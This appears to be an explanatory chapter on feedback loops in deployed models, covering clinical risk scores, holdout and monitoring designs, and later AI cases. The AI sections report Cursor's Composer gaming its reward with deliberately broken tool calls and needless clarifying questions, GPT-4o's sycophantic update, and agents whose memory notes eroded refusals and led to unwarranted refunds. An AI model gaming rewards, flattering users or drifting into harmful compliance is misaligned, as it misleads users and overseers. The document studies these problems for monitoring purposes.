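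Retraining provably converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat stretches) and a small change in the model's weights changes the data only slightly. The hospital's 20% cutoff violates the last condition because a tiny change in the prediction can change whether the whole group is treated.

Suppose the doctors respond more gradually. They treat everyone in the group if the prediction is 30%, half of them if it is 15%, and a proportional share for other predictions up to 30%. If the prediction is r, the share who fall ill is

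30% − r/2.

Retraining now moves the prediction from 30% to 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, until it settles at 20%. Doctors then treat two-thirds of the group, and 20 patients out of 100 fall ill. The prediction bias is zero, so retraining no longer changes the prediction, but five more patients fall ill than under the first model.

The stable model isn't the most accurate either. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest performative risk "performatively optimal". Under squared-error loss, the optimal prediction in this example is 27.5%.

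| Model | Prediction | Ill, out of 100 | Prediction bias | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 15 | +15 points | 0.150 |
| Performatively optimal | 27.5% | 16.25 | +11.25 points | 0.149 |
| Performatively stable | 20% | 20 | 0 | 0.160 |

The optimal model overstates the risk, which leads doctors to treat more patients. Illness then becomes rarer and easier to predict, so the model's average error is smaller. The model still doesn't minimize illness, because the loss doesn't include it.

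Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and the model has only a weak effect on the data. Outside such conditions, the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a form of retraining that prevents large jumps between versions. This may help a system settle, but a hospital would still need to know whether the resulting model was good. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of cases, which leaves out the seasons, epidemics and price changes that make retraining necessary.

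### Predictions that make themselves true

Intensive care doctors distinguish models that become victims of their own success, like the one in the hospital example, from self-fulfilling prophecies. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates self-fulfilling prophecies with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital reserves ECMO, which is scarce and can cause serious complications, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients, and the hospital continues to exclude them even if better machines could now save some.

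This is hard to detect from prediction bias. Among 20 such patients, the model would predict 1.8 survivors and none would survive, but that would happen by chance about 15% of the time even if its predictions were correct. After retraining, the bias is zero.

Measured accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model helps or harms. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models harm patients while still distinguishing well between those who will and won't have the outcome. It also finds that a decline in this ability after release may be a sign that the model is helping. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that some predictors shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the real outcomes. A hospital may therefore still not know whether its model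 does good, even if the predictions pass every check against outcomes.

Scotland's SPARRA score estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and family doctors can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could already see scores from the third version throughout that period. If they had given extra care to people with some risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the new training data, and doctors using the new score could divert care away from the people who needed it.

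Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This avoids the underestimate without taking any patients out of care, but makes calibration and ranking slightly worse. It is a sensible precaution for one update. If it were repeated over many updates, however, scores could never fall, so doctors would still see a high score after the risk had dropped, perhaps because of a new drug.

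### Withholding the score from some patients

A hospital could learn the untreated risk directly if it left some patients unscored. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes not calculating scores for a random group of patients, so that their doctors treat them as they would have before the model existed. The hospital trains the next version of the model only on this group. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace this group, since doctors left them untreated partly because of their scores.

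Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has a slight risk of its own, so doctors prescribe it only to women who are likely enough to benefit. Women in the holdout group would go without the score, and some who needed aspirin would probably not get it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks ethically tenuous but argue that refusing can be worse. A holdout confines the harm from poor predictions to one group, whereas a biased update affects everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from a well-chosen holdout grows as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. With eight times as many patients, that harm is four times as great, while the harm from a lasting error in everyone's score would be eight times as great.

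That argument is about totals, and the women without a score are left worse off so that later patients can benefit. In the earlier hospital example, suppose the doctors wouldn't treat anyone in the 30% group without the model's warning. The hospital would need to withhold the warning for about 50 patients to have an 80% chance of discovering, with a test at the 5% level, that the true risk was only 15%. If the model was right, seven or eight of them would fall ill unnecessarily. Checking for a true risk of 25% would take about 500 patients and, in that case, cause about 75 avoidable illnesses. Few ethics committees would accept that for a serious illness with a proven treatment, though they might accept withholding a reminder call.

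Balcarcel and colleagues discuss a related design that randomly assigns whole hospitals or wards to use the model or not. This measures whether the model helps patients, which prediction bias can't do. But such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may need replacing.

### Randomized treatment and causal assumptions

Another option is to give everyone a score but partly randomize the treatment. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study a model that predicts whether a patient will need to return to the hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment within five days.

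The invented figures below show how randomization helps. The model correctly predicts each group's risk without treatment. A lottery assigns treatment to 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk ones.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Untreated | Ill among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Low risk | 100 | 10% | 80 | 8 |

The average predicted risk is 20%, but only 14 of the 100 untreated patients fall ill, since most of them come from the low-risk group. A monitor that simply compared these figures would find a bias of six points in a correct model. The remedy is to divide each count by that group's chance of going untreated:

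6/0.2 + 8/0.8 = 40 illnesses among 200 patients, or 20%.

If doctors choose the treatment themselves, the hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of getting each treatment and make two assumptions. The first, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. The second, conditional exchangeability, is that nothing outside the records influences both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. The hospital can't verify conditional exchangeability from its records. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors who trust it may treat every high-risk patient, leaving no untreated high-risk patients for comparison.

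We may also be able to avoid the weights by comparing predictions with outcomes among untreated patients, separately at each level of prediction. In the table, six of the 20 untreated high-risk patients fell ill (30%), as did eight of the 80 untreated low-risk patients (10%). Both rates match the model's predictions.

Feng and colleagues compared both approaches in 12 simulated settings, in which patients' risks changed suddenly after the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when risks changed for everyone, because its measure had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Of the monitors that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked whether the predictions were overconfident for any group, a check that needs no weights. Randomizing treatment made little difference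 to that monitor. For the others, randomizing sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment and slowed it down when the change affected those without one. A hospital may therefore not need to randomize treatment, provided it can defend the assumption about unrecorded influences.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

An earlier paper on the same problem, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), showed that checking calibration among untreated patients can work even when doctors notice things the records leave out. Suppose doctors spot the frailest patients in the 30% group and treat them, so only 25% of the untreated patients fall ill. If that five-point gap stays constant, a later rise from 25% to 35% among the untreated still reveals a ten-point rise in the whole group. The monitor therefore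 has to look for changes in the untreated patients' rate rather than check whether it matches the prediction.

The gap may not stay constant. Doctors who suspect that a model has deteriorated may rely more on their own judgment, which changes who goes untreated. When Feng and colleagues simulated this shift occurring at the same time as the change in risks, the monitor's power to detect that change fell by 30%. Too much trust in the model can also hide a failure. If doctors treat nearly everyone above a 50% risk, and the model has become inaccurate mainly for those patients, hardly any untreated cases remain to reveal the problem. In such cases, Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding the model's recommendations, "when it is deemed ethical".

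The method also requires any system that retrains to use separate outcomes for monitoring and for training the next version. Otherwise, the monitor's statistical guarantee fails. Feng and colleagues tried this on hospital records of nausea after surgery, retraining a model after every ten patients and using 40% of the data for training and 60% for monitoring. The monitor detected no loss of calibration in the retrained model, while a model that never changed triggered an alarm in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison suggests that retraining helped, but monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020, ten months after monitoring of the fixed one.

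### Code models trained on users' reactions

Doctors change a model's outcomes by treating patients. Some systems train directly on their users' approval, so the measure that engineers watch may be the one that training raises. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

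0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favors showing it only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things. The training method needs reactions to the current model, since reactions to an earlier one no longer show how the current one behaves. This is why Cursor releases new versions every couple of hours.

The updated Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had the convenience of seeing far fewer unwanted ones. But the acceptance rate is close to what the reward targets, so its rise mostly shows that the training worked and is weaker evidence of whether the accepted code was good.

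For Composer, the model for larger tasks, each cycle turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues compared the new version with the previous one in live use. They found that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. They don't publish the full reward, but it is based on users' responses and Composer's edits, so the first two results probably measure something close to what the model was trained to improve, too.

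Training also found ways to raise the reward without doing the work. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure costs 1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at some task. Attempting it has an expected reward of

0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4,

while a deliberately broken call costs nothing. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. When Composer asked the needless clarifying questions described earlier, the telling figure was the rate at which it edited code. The reward depended on the edits that Composer made, but it set no target for how often it should make them. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the broken calls.

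They argue that such exploits are more common with live training but easier to catch, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them, and each exploit becomes a bug report. This is plausible when a programmer finds a file still unedited, but much less plausible when the exploit consists of pleasing the user.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

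OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model update passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

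The tests on prepared questions generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. A small number of users then tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such trials track measures including thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

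The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users' approval was weak evidence because training had already rewarded it, just as long-run coverage is weak evidence about a model when a corrector enforces that coverage. The table compares this case with Cursor's.

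| Measurement | Was it also a training target? | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of Tab's suggestions | Yes, or close to it | Improvement |
| Lasting edits and dissatisfied messages, Composer | Probably close to it | Improvement |
| How often Composer edits code | Not directly | Needless questions |
| Thumbs ratings, GPT-4o | Yes | Improvement |
| Expert testers' impressions, GPT-4o | No | Something slightly off |

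At both companies, the signs of trouble came from measurements that training didn't directly reward. Two cases prove little, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they often had, overruling them was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence is a proxy or a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release. The sycophancy tests may matter most, because they turn a vague impression into a number. For example, engineers could ask the model each of several questions twice, with the user favoring opposite answers, and count how often the model agrees with the user both times.

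### Agents that change their own memory

A system can also drift without an engineer choosing a new reward. Some agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, save notes on past tasks that can change how they handle later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote notes summarizing the strategies it had used. The model's weights never changed. Shao and colleagues then asked the agent to write harmful programs, first without the notes and then with them.

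| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful programs produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning, which told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Counting solved software problems would not have revealed the drop in refusals, because none of those problems tested whether the agent would refuse.

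Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps while models trained for 200 steps on tasks they had generated themselves, and safety trended steadily downward. It fell even when the generated tasks contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterward raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Memory could also cause a sudden failure. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's behavior was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Monitoring customer ratings would not have revealed the problem. Shao and colleagues detected it by giving the agent a separate set of ten test requests every ten rounds. Each request moves the result by ten percentage points, so the experiment shows that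 a single event can cause such a failure but not how often it happens. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for current ones.

### Keeping some measurements out of training

Leest and colleagues define validating a model in use as checking that the system meets its goals, independently of the quality metrics it was trained on. Engineers can make this check independent by withholding cases or by withholding measures, and the two methods solve different problems.

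Withheld cases, such as the randomly placed yarn ad and the patients without a score, help when the measure is sound but the system has distorted the data. A hospital that also wants to train its next model on those patients has to divide them, because it can't check the model on the same patients it trained on. With 1,000 withheld patients, it might train the model on 600 and check it on the other 400.

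Withheld cases would not have helped OpenAI much. People whose ratings were never used in training also enjoy flattery, so their ratings would probably have been just as high. Engineers need a different measure here, such as the paired questions about sycophancy or, for Cursor, whether code that users accepted had to be repaired a month later.

Such measures lose some of their value each time engineers act on them. Cursor responded to the needless questions by changing Composer's reward to stabilize the rate of editing, so a stable rate is now weaker evidence that Composer is behaving well. Using a measure to choose between versions also makes it less reliable, even if the test results never enter the reward. Suppose engineers train 20 candidates that all give sycophantic answers 10% of the time, test each on 200 questions, and release the one with the best result. The sampling error is about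 two percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 6%. A second test of only the chosen version would show a rate of about 10%.

Withholding test data from training wastes information once the data has revealed a problem. If a test reveals flattery, the company should use it to train the flattery away, and if a group of patients reveals the true risk, the next model should learn from them. The engineers then need new questions or new patients for the next check, which costs money and, in a hospital, may harm some patients. For a chatbot or a code editor, a few hundred new questions per release are cheap, so companies have little excuse for not having them.
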